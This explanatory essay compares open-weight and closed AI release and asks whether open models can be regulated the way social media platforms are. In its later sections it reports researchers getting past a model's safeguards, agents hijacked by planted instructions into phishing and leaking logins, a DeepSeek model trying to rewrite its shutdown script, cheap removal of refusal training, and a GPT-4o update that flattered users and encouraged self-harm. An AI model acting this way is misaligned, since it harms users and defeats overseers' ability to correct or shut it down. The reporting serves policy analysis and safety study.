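# Open and closed release of AI models, and whether open models can be regulated the way social media is

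## What open and closed release mean

In a closed release, the developer keeps the AI model on computers it controls and lets other people use it as a service. In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China publish weights, as do Mistral in France and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon in the United States. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, models with downloadable weights made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) in 2025.

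A company that runs its model as a service can monitor how customers use it, and a government can order that company to make changes. When a developer publishes a model's weights, they pass to people the developer doesn't know. Some people in AI policy therefore argue that governments can regulate social media because a few companies run it, but that the same approach may fail with open models.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

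A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, the developer's computers process trillions of tokens (fragments of text) and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. In a 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the weights as what determines a model's behaviour, though the architecture, training data and training procedure all affect how good the result is.

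To run a model, someone needs the weights, a program that applies them to an input, and hardware that can hold all the weights in memory and calculate quickly. For the largest models, the hardware is the hardest of these to get. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. Only 55 billion of them are used to produce any one token, which reduces the calculation needed, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model's licence and running costs, lists the smallest official version at 626 gigabytes and the minimum hardware as four GB300 or eight B200 chips, both current data-centre hardware. So only people who can buy or rent such machines can run a model of this size, though smaller open models need far less.

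A service usually adds layers between the user and the model's weights. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes the main ones: a system prompt, a standing instruction that the service attaches to every request; filters that screen inputs and outputs; and the application that users see. Two services with identical weights can behave very differently because of these layers. A person who downloads only the weights gets none of them.

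Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. A developer might add text in a language that the original training data lacked, or a health-care firm might add its own medical records. This takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expects the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also be used for harmful purposes, such as removing a model's safeguards. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, but the developer keeps the weights and sets the limits. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without asking. They can also, without any new data, store the weights at lower precision to save memory, remove some of them, or merge several models into one.

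Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. It does not require access to the weights, so keeping a model closed does not fully prevent it. A customer can collect the service's answers and train on them even if the terms of service forbid it. Among open licences, DeepSeek's terms for its R1 model expressly permit distillation, while the licence for Ergo, on KIberblick's reading, has no rule about training other models on Ergo's outputs.

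### The degrees of release

Every model starts in internal use, and a developer can leave it there. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that late in the development of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the company's engineers gave an early version of it most of their work on optimising low-level chip code.

The next most open form of release is a hosted chatbot, which people use through a website or an app while the model runs on machines the developer controls. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a familiar example, and Amazon (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the current generation of closed models. An application programming interface, or API, gives other people's software similar access. A program sends text and receives the model's answer, and the developer charges by the token. A firm can build a whole product on a model without having a copy of it. Business customers use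 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is also closed, through an API.

Developers sometimes give selected partners access that the public does not get. The UK AI Safety Institute evaluated OpenAI's o1 in 2024 before the model's full release, and NTIA describes an arrangement in which only vetted researchers receive the weights. This kind of release is hard to rank on a single scale from closed to open, because a partner with the weights has much more access than an API customer, while a partner testing a chatbot early may only have what the public will get a few weeks later.

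When someone downloads a model, its weights leave the developer's computers. Many developers attach a restrictive licence, and Ergo's is a recent example. According to KIberblick, anyone may use Ergo commercially, fine-tune it, pass it on or sell it, so long as the licence is included with each copy. A company that offers Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract once its corporate group's total revenue, not just its revenue from Ergo, passes 20 million US dollars in twelve months. A use policy that applies to everyone forbids fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberate circumvention of the model's safeguards. Terms like these deter people who mind breaking them, and NTIA notes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

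A free licence drops nearly all such conditions. The MIT licence, which programmers have used for decades, requires little more than credit to the original author. DeepSeek chose it for R1 in 2025, and Alibaba also released Qwen3 under permissive terms.

The most open releases include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can check what went into the model and try to rebuild it. Leading companies rarely release this much. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten prominent models and found none with fully open training data. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 came closest, with some of its data and all of its training code public. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, does publish its smaller OLMo models with data and code.

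A single model can move along this range. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a chatbot and through an API in July 2026. It released the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). NTIA calls this pattern staged release and says it can improve safety because problems can emerge at one stage before the developer widens access. Moonshot, however, said it held back the weights because it was still settling technical details with the companies that would run the model.

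### Why "open weight" is not "open source"

The phrase "open source" comes from software, where it has a fairly exact meaning. Programmers write source code, and anyone who has the code and a suitable licence can run the program, study it, change it and share the result. Some licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require people who distribute a changed version to keep it open too, while others, such as the MIT licence, do not. Under either kind of licence, the source code is nearly everything a person needs to run and change the program.

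Someone who downloads a model's weights gets less than that. They can run and change the model, but without the training data and code they cannot rebuild it or find out what it learned from. Kimi K3 is a generous release by the standards of the largest models. According to Moonshot's announcement in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, the company published the weights, a technical report on its training methods and three of the engineering tools it had used in training. The announcement does not list any training data.

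A model's licence also affects whether it counts as open. Meta promoted its Llama models as open source, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and everyone else had to follow a policy that listed forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, objected in 2023 that Llama's licence did not meet it. Critics call such labelling "openwashing". Nobel and colleagues point out that it can help a company legally as well as improve its reputation, because some laws treat models with open licences more leniently.

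They argue more broadly that even "open weight" and "closed" are too coarse. They describe an AI system as a stack of eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Different parties control these components, and each can be more or less open regardless of the others. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts but keeps its weights private. Google published the weights of Gemma 3 under a restrictive licence but kept the training code private. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers train on, is free to everyone, but almost no developer publishes logs of how people use its models. The OECD makes a similar point but divides a model into only three parts: code, documentation and data.

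The components also limit one another. An application with public code is still partly closed if it depends on a closed model. Open weights that run only on scarce chips are usable mainly by people who can get those chips. Nobel and colleagues conclude that openness is not inherently good or bad, and that lawmakers should ask which component to open, how far and for what purpose. They criticize policymakers for treating openness as a single feature, and cite the NTIA report as an example because it focuses almost entirely on weights. That seems a little harsh, since the report describes a spectrum of openness and a presidential order had instructed NTIA to study models with widely available weights.

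Weights also deserve particular attention when considering who keeps control, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have made. A company can still replace a system prompt it has published or close an API it has opened. The other components, especially hardware, still matter because they determine how many people can use the copied weights.

### Who controls a hosted model and a downloaded one

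The table compares a model that its developer hosts with one that other people have downloaded. The right-hand column largely follows NTIA's account of what changes once weights are public.

| Who can... | Model hosted by its developer | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| see how people use it? | The developer | Whoever runs the copy; not the developer |
| refuse a user? | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, for its own customers only |
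| correct a fault? | The developer, for all users at once | The developer can publish a new version, but each holder decides whether to adopt it |
| change the model? | The developer, and customers as far as the service allows | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware |
| withdraw it? | The developer | Nobody, once copies have spread |

A company may choose not to use these powers. KIberblick reports that Amazon's cloud service promises not to store what customers send to Ergo. Most people who use a very large open model will reach it through a cloud company that has downloaded the weights, rather than run it on their own machines. That company can refuse its own customers much as a closed developer can, but a customer it turns away can try another host.

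### The parties between chip and user

Several kinds of company are involved in bringing an AI model to its users. Nvidia and Google design many of the specialised chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. The developer trains the model on these chips. If it publishes the weights, it usually puts them in a repository, a website that stores the files and lets anyone download them. The largest repository for AI models is Hugging Face. A cloud company owns or rents data centres and runs the model for others. Another firm may then build a product on the model, perhaps a customer-support tool or a program for doctors, and the user often deals only with that firm. Rules can apply to each of these parties, but their chances of success differ greatly from one party to another.

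One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon designs AI chips, developed Ergo, and sells access to it through its cloud service Bedrock. It also offers the model in Kiro, its tool for programmers (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). But the weights are also on Hugging Face, so customers can download them and run the model without Amazon's services.

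The roles are more separate with Kimi K3. More than ten companies besides Moonshot sell access to it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Some, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, run the weights on their own infrastructure and bear the cost of every answer. A reseller holds no weights and forwards its customers' requests to a company that does. Moonshot's licence resembles MIT's, except that firms selling access to models need a commercial agreement once their group's revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months. In August 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30 per cent of what they would earn from hosting the model, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

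## Why social media can be regulated through a few companies, and why open models may not be

Only Meta runs Facebook, and every post, recommendation and advertisement on it passes through Meta's computers, so a government that wants something changed there can order Meta to change it. Most social media law depends on a single company having this control. More than ten companies sell access to Kimi K3, and the argument that open AI models will be harder to regulate depends on this difference.

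### How the law reaches a platform

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets general rules for online platforms and stricter rules for the largest ones. The stricter rules apply once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a service that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires companies to disclose their user numbers every six months, so they supply much of the evidence for their own designation. Peers (2026), a law professor, lists Meta, X, Google and LinkedIn among the American companies with designated services, and AliExpress, TikTok, Temu and Shein among the Chinese ones. There were 28 designated services after the Commission's additions in August 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’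 in the EU*.

Starting four months after its designation, a company must assess at least once a year how its service might spread illegal content, harm children or people's health, or damage elections and fundamental rights. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and it must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. These duties make sense only for a company that has certain kinds of control over its own service.

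| What the company must be able to do | DSA duties that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Remove | Act on reports of illegal content, giving priority to reports from approved experts; suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning |
| Rank | Explain the main criteria its recommender system uses; adapt that system where it adds to a risk |
| Report | Publish user numbers; keep the documents behind each risk assessment for three years and give them to the Commission on request |
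| Open itself to audit | Pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to data and premises |

The Commission relies mainly on fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If a breach causes serious harm and continues after every other remedy has been tried, the Commission can ask a national regulator to seek a restriction on access to the service.

Recent cases show how much of a service these duties cover. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, by Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a 200 million euro fine for the online marketplace Temu, which had based its risk assessment on general information about e-commerce and had not examined whether its own recommender system promoted illegal products. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook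 and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. On 3 December 2026 it issued another against Meta over scam advertisements. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities, make it easier to report scams in bulk and warn banks early about suspicious content. Meta can do all of this because it sells the advertisements, holds the accounts and runs the reporting system.

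American law takes nearly the opposite approach. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects a platform from liability for what its users post, and also protects it when it removes material in good faith. It doesn't require a company to remove, rank, report or audit anything. But Congress assumed that companies could remove posts, since it wanted them to moderate without becoming liable for whatever they missed. The immunity has exceptions, and in those areas a company may need to be able to remove posts. It doesn't cover copyright claims, for example, so a host that wants protection from damages has to take infringing material down promptly once the owner complains.

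AI companies probably can't rely on the same immunity. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) report that legal experts broadly agree language models will not have it. Because a chatbot composes its own answers rather than carrying other people's words, its operator is more exposed to lawsuits than the operator of a social network. But a person harmed by the output of a downloaded model would have to find whoever ran the copy, or persuade a court that the developer was at fault for publishing the weights.

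In 2024, Congress passed a law that could shut off TikTok in the United States. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. The US Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains that, starting on 19 January 2025, the law forbade companies in the United States from providing services to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its US operation separated from Chinese control. The Court upheld the law two days before that deadline.

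The prohibition applies mainly to the app stores and hosting firms TikTok relies on, so it could work without ByteDance's cooperation. TikTok stopped working in the United States for part of a day when the deadline came, and Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores until February. Millions of people still had the app on their phones, but it is of little use without servers to send it videos. A downloaded AI model doesn't depend on its developer's servers, because it runs on whatever machine holds the weights.

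### Schneier and Waldo's essay of 2023

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo were early to say that AI might escape regulation of this kind. *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023) appeared in May 2023, three months after Meta released its language model LLaMA. Meta had meant the weights for researchers, but someone leaked them, and hobbyists and academics quickly began to adapt the model, which they could customise in a few hours on a mid-priced laptop. The essay lists five open models that had appeared within a few months, including Alpaca and StableLM, most of them derived from LLaMA.

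Schneier and Waldo concluded that governments could no longer regulate AI by dictating what research and development people may do, because too many researchers were doing too many different things in too many countries. That left two options: regulating how people use the technology, though "only for those who pay attention to the law", or offering incentives, such as rewards for particular applications. The essay contrasts this with regulating large technology companies in general. It doesn't discuss social media law, but others have since applied the contrast to social media.

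The strongest open models of 2026 come from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which a regulator can at least identify. Schneier and Waldo expected communities of enthusiasts to come close to the big companies' results on home machines, and that prediction has dated. The strongest open models are too large for a laptop, but *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes more than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 that can run smaller ones of about 120 billion weights. A great many people can therefore run and alter a useful open model, even though relatively few organisations can make a leading one.

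### The argument in numbered premises

Schneier and Waldo do not set out the comparison with social media formally, and neither do most people who make it. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. Rules for platforms work through a company's continuing control of its service.
2. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control.
3. Many parties, in many countries, hold or make capable models.
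4. Governments cannot regulate anyone else in the chain from chip to user in the developer's place.

Therefore, regulating a few large developers cannot by itself govern the use of capable models.

If only the second premise were true, governments could forbid publication. The third premise is meant to rule this out, since a government can stop only the developers within its reach, and people can download a similar model from elsewhere. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this point in 2023, after two US senators wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he said that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to how widely language models spread, since an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had already released a better one, Falcon.

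The conclusion that regulating large developers isn't enough by itself needs only the first three premises. The fourth determines how worried a government should be about it. If the fourth is false, and governments can get what they want by regulating cloud companies, chip sellers or the websites that distribute weights, the conclusion still holds but matters much less, because other rules could make up the difference.

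Schneier and Waldo drew the stronger conclusion that, incentives aside, governments could regulate only use. That doesn't follow from the four premises. The second premise is about what a developer can do after publication, and a government can still impose duties before it, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. Such duties can't control what people later do with the weights, but they can affect which weights people get and when.

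The stronger conclusion also requires that capable models be so common and so cheap to make that delaying or changing any one of them achieves nothing. This was easier to believe of the small models that students were adapting on laptops in 2023 than it is of a model the size of Kimi K3. It may still be true of abilities that many small models already have. A government could then find that regulating developers is worthwhile mainly for the most advanced abilities.

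### Hard cases for the first premise

Many services don't fit the clean division between controllable platforms and uncontrollable AI that the comparison of social media with open models suggests.

The EU, for example, can treat ChatGPT much like a platform without writing a new law. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in a press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT would come under the DSA's strictest rules as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to do so. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. From January 2027, the company must assess and reduce risks, submit to audits, give approved researchers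 access to data and publish an archive of the advertisements it shows.

The law doesn't fit ChatGPT perfectly, because the designation relies on its search function and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function might count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they leave the question open. These difficulties come from the wording of a law written before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI could comply in practice however the question is settled.

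Courts can use the same control. Ferrari describes a January 2026 order in which a US federal judge required OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified conversations to news organisations suing it over copyright. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. Regulators can also act against a developer of open models when it runs a service. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app because it unlawfully sent users' data to China, and Italy's regulator barred DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. Neither action affected DeepSeek's published weights, which a German company can run on its own server without sending any data to China.

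The DSA's threshold would also be awkward to apply to a downloaded model, since it is based on how many people use a service. If ten companies each offered the same open model to five million Europeans, the model would have 50 million users, but each company would be far below the threshold of 45 million. No company would count the people who run the model at home.

Mastodon, by contrast, is social media without a company in charge. It is free software that anyone can use to run a small social network on their own server, and the servers exchange posts with one another. The European Commission (2026), for example, has its own server. The organisation that develops Mastodon can't delete a post from a server that someone else runs, and it can't take the software back. In 2019 Gab, a network popular with the far right, moved to a modified copy of Mastodon's code over the developers' objections.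 Many server operators responded by cutting their servers off from Gab's, but Gab stayed online.

Each Mastodon server has an operator who can delete posts and suspend accounts, so the law can place duties on someone. But there are thousands of these operators, and many are volunteers. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) explains that the act's rules for platforms below the 45 million threshold exempt micro and small enterprises, and that exemption would cover many Mastodon servers. An open model hosted by many companies poses a similar problem, because an order to one host doesn't bind the others.

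Encrypted messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal are each run by an organisation, but end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading what people send. It can't comply with a duty to find illegal messages unless it redesigns the service. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gave the regulator, Ofcom, the power to require scanning for child abuse material even in private messages. Before the act passed, ministers conceded that Ofcom would not use the power on encrypted services until scanning was technically feasible, and Signal said it would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption. The EU has tended to avoid the problem. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that when the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but not the messaging.

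Yet a messaging company can still close accounts, act on messages that recipients report and change the app for everybody. In 2019 WhatsApp limited users everywhere to forwarding a message to five chats at a time to slow the spread of rumours, and it didn't need to read any messages to do so. The developer of a downloaded model can't impose such a change on existing copies.

File sharing is the closest precedent for published weights. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers but kept a central index of who had which song. American courts ordered it to block infringing files, and it shut down in 2001. Later systems such as Gnutella and BitTorrent had no central index. Record companies won cases against several firms that distributed file-sharing software, but the sharing continued because the networks ran on users' own computers. The US record industry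 also sued thousands of individuals before abandoning that campaign in 2008. Cheap legal services such as Spotify probably reduced music piracy more than the lawsuits did, which gives some support to Schneier and Waldo's preference for incentives.

LLaMA's weights spread in much the same way after the leak. Muffett, in *Michael Nielsen*, quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen about a flyer on a street pole in San Francisco that had a QR code for downloading the weights. The comparison is limited, however, because anyone who copied a song could play it, while the largest models need hardware that few people own. What happened after Napster is therefore a better guide to the future of models that run on a laptop than to that of a much larger model like Kimi K3.

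Rules for platforms work when somebody has continuing control. This is usually the company, but it may also be an app store, a hosting firm or the operator of a small server. The important distinction is between things people reach through an operator and things they can copy and run themselves. Social media and AI both include examples of each.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Europe can tolerate a lightly regulated Mastodon because most people use the large platforms, so rules for those platforms cover most scam advertisements and most children. Rules for the large hosts of open models might similarly cover most everyday use. Covering most users is much less reassuring when a handful of people could cause the harm, as with a serious cyberattack, because the people most likely to cause it have the strongest reason to run their own copy of a model.

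### Whether lessons from social media carry over

Several writers think governments should apply lessons from social media to AI. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, makes the most systematic case, comparing the two feature by feature. Both record what users do, personalise and moderate content, and reveal little about how they work. But a chatbot talks with one person instead of connecting people, and its content is usually moderated before anyone sees it, often without the user noticing. Appel judges that for regulation these are mostly differences "in degree", and she recommends measures already tried on social media, including access for researchers, independent oversight boards and compulsory audits.

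Her argument works well for hosted services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which make up most of her examples of generative AI. The DSA's extension to ChatGPT two years later is close to what she had in mind. Her argument works less well for open models, because several of the shared features, such as recording what users do, belong to the service around a model, not to the weights. An auditor could still test the weights, perhaps more thoroughly than those of a closed model, but would have no records of how people used them.

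Schneier returned to the subject with the data scientist Nathan Sanders in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024). They name five attributes through which social media harmed society and which they also find in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation. They predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put advertisements into conversations, where people would find them harder to recognise than in search results. ChatGPT has since begun to carry advertisements, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would extend them across Europe. As remedies, Schneier and Sanders suggest disclosure rules, penalties, competition law and a right for users to take their data elsewhere.

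Schneier's essay with Sanders is largely about different harms from the one he wrote with Waldo a year earlier, which argued that regulating the large players would not be enough. The two essays may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Surveillance, lock-in and monopoly come from companies that hold on to their users, and a model people can run for themselves may reduce all three. Schneier and Sanders cite open-source AI as proof that corporations don't have to control the technology. Open models don't offer the same benefit for virality, because a person can use one to produce false posts as easily as with a closed model, and perhaps with less chance of being stopped.

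The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts the whole analogy. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) argues that nobody knows whether early regulation would have made social media better. Americans still disagree about the aim, since some want platforms to remove more content and others want them to remove less. Even when they agree on the aim, they disagree about how to achieve it. Congress has failed for years to pass a national privacy law, partly because its members can't settle whether individuals should be able to sue and whether federal law should override state law. ITIF adds that well-meant rules can backfire, citing a measure against online sex trafficking that it says put sex workers in danger.

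The objection about aims is strong for political speech but weaker for scam advertisements or child abuse material, which hardly anyone defends. The DSA also shows that a large legislature can agree on a broad law for platforms, though it passed nearly two decades after Facebook began, and it is too early to tell whether Europeans are better off for it. ITIF's argument also leaves out what happens if the technology spreads beyond a government's control while the government waits. Waiting to see what harm a product does is safer when someone can still change the product afterwards.

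### Control points or political will

Governments were slow to regulate social media and often did it badly. This may be because they lacked control points, meaning places where a rule can bind someone who can prevent harm, or because they had control points and didn't use them.

For the large platforms, the evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Meta could have verified its advertisers' identities at any time. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and reached only a preliminary finding in December 2026. By then, the risk of scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, Xinhua reports. Where a legislature did give firm orders, companies had the means to follow them. A 2017 German law gave large platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts, with fines of up to 50 million euros.

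TikTok is an even clearer example. The law was strong enough to take the service offline, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it. Techdirt's *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025) complained that the app was still widely available in November 2025. Investors friendly to Trump eventually took control of the US business. Mike Masnick, a longstanding critic of the ban, wrote in Techdirt in July 2026 that ByteDance had kept a 19.9 per cent stake and that users had never needed to switch to a new app. By then, government lawyers had decided that officials could use TikTok on government devices again.

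Schneier and Sanders blame the lack of political will on the money that technology companies give to members of Congress, while ITIF attributes it to sincere disagreement. Both probably played a part. Whatever their political will, American governments are also restricted by the First Amendment in telling a platform which lawful posts to carry or promote, and in 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about its feed can be protected expression. A shortage of control points explains why encrypted messages and decentralised networks are hard to regulate, but it explains little of the difficulty with regulating Facebook.

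This record gives little reason to assume that closed models would be well regulated, since a government can have every control point it needs and still do nothing for years. People who warn that open models will escape regulation sometimes seem to make that assumption. A fair comparison would set open models against closed models under the slow and uneven oversight that platforms have had.

Late regulation can still work on a platform, because the company keeps its control for as long as it runs the service. The European Commission can order Meta in 2027 to fix a fault that Meta identified years earlier, and the fix will reach every Facebook user in the EU. But if a government decides in 2027 that an open model published in 2023 was too dangerous to release, the developer cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

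## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both, and the company switched them off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

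Anthropic could do this because it had never published the weights. The second premise of the argument about open models is that a developer who publishes them gives up control. But publication ends only some forms of control and weakens others. A developer may want to withdraw a model, correct it, see how people use it, refuse some users, or rely on the safeguards it trained into the weights.

### Recall

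The order came in a private letter and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers.

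The order's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, though it had advised companies in three opinions, the first from 2009, that remote use of software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers went to court over the order. The withdrawal was still technically simple, because every copy ran on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners. The letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was removing a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

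If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had three days to download them before the letter came. Commerce could have told Anthropic to stop distributing the files, and Hugging Face might have taken them down, but neither company could have deleted copies on other people's servers. American export rules also generally exclude software already public, so Commerce would probably have needed another law.

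A government could make it illegal to host or use a model whose weights are public, and most large companies would obey. But a ban cannot bring back weights that people have already downloaded, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* concedes even though it argues for barring American firms from hosting some Chinese models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights later that year and people were soon downloading them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

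A developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. If it withdraws the weights within hours, it may keep the number of copies small, but it can't know that there are none. People who build on a downloaded model may welcome this. Companies that relied on Fable 5 lost it for nearly three weeks because of a dispute they had no part in, and nobody can cut off a company running its own copy that way.

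### Correction

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It is debatable whether the fix justified these extra false alarms, since Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack demonstration in the report. But once Anthropic decided on the fix, it was able to apply it to every user.

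Whether people adopt a corrected version of an open model depends on whom the fault hurts. Some faults hurt the user, such as a weakness that lets outsiders hijack an agent. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. Anyone who runs such an agent, including a cloud company that hosts it for others, has good reason to install a fix.

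Other faults help a user hurt someone else, and a user who wants that help will keep the old version. The developer therefore can't correct these faults for the users it most needs to reach.

### Monitoring and refusing users

Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get past the safeguards and shut down the successful ones. A developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines this way. It can still monitor its own service, if it runs one, and ask hosting companies what they see.

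A developer may also be able to track where its model goes. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that show whether two models come from separate training runs, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone. The developer can also build a watermark into the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies the model later, though researchers still struggle to make one that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. Someone can use these tools to identify a model they are able to examine, but not to find out what a person does with a private copy.

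A developer that publishes weights also loses the power to refuse users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic decided who got which. On 26 June, while the order was still in force, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to have Mythos 5 back, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A developer can't choose between users this way once the weights are public, because everyone gets the same file. Even with a hosted model, a developer can't always exclude only the intended group. Anthropic had to cut off all users to meet Commerce's demand that it refuse foreigners.

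Some technical schemes would let a developer share most of a model and still be able to block its use. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's servers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. Another scheme encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than any leading model has. Casper and colleagues don't count either scheme as an open-weight release, because the user can't run the whole model independently, but they see both as possible steps toward one.

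With a private copy, then, the developer loses both powers entirely. Where another company hosts the model, they pass to that company.

### Safeguards that stay behind, and safeguards that come off

Fable 5's classifiers run on Anthropic's service, so if Anthropic had published the weights, copies run elsewhere would have lacked them. DeepSeek acknowledges the same about its own models in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will assess a model separately for its online service and for open release. If it plans to publish a model, it will test that model without the service's guardrails.

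A provider's filters can make a large difference to how a model behaves. The safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried in 12 per cent of cases with the filters on and in 40 per cent without them.

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training remains in the weights when people download them, but it can be removed cheaply. Casper and colleagues write that even when a model's safeguards withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), an attack on that scale may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them troublesome.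 Many users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of altered models without refusals on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, although OpenAI had delayed that model for extra safety tests.

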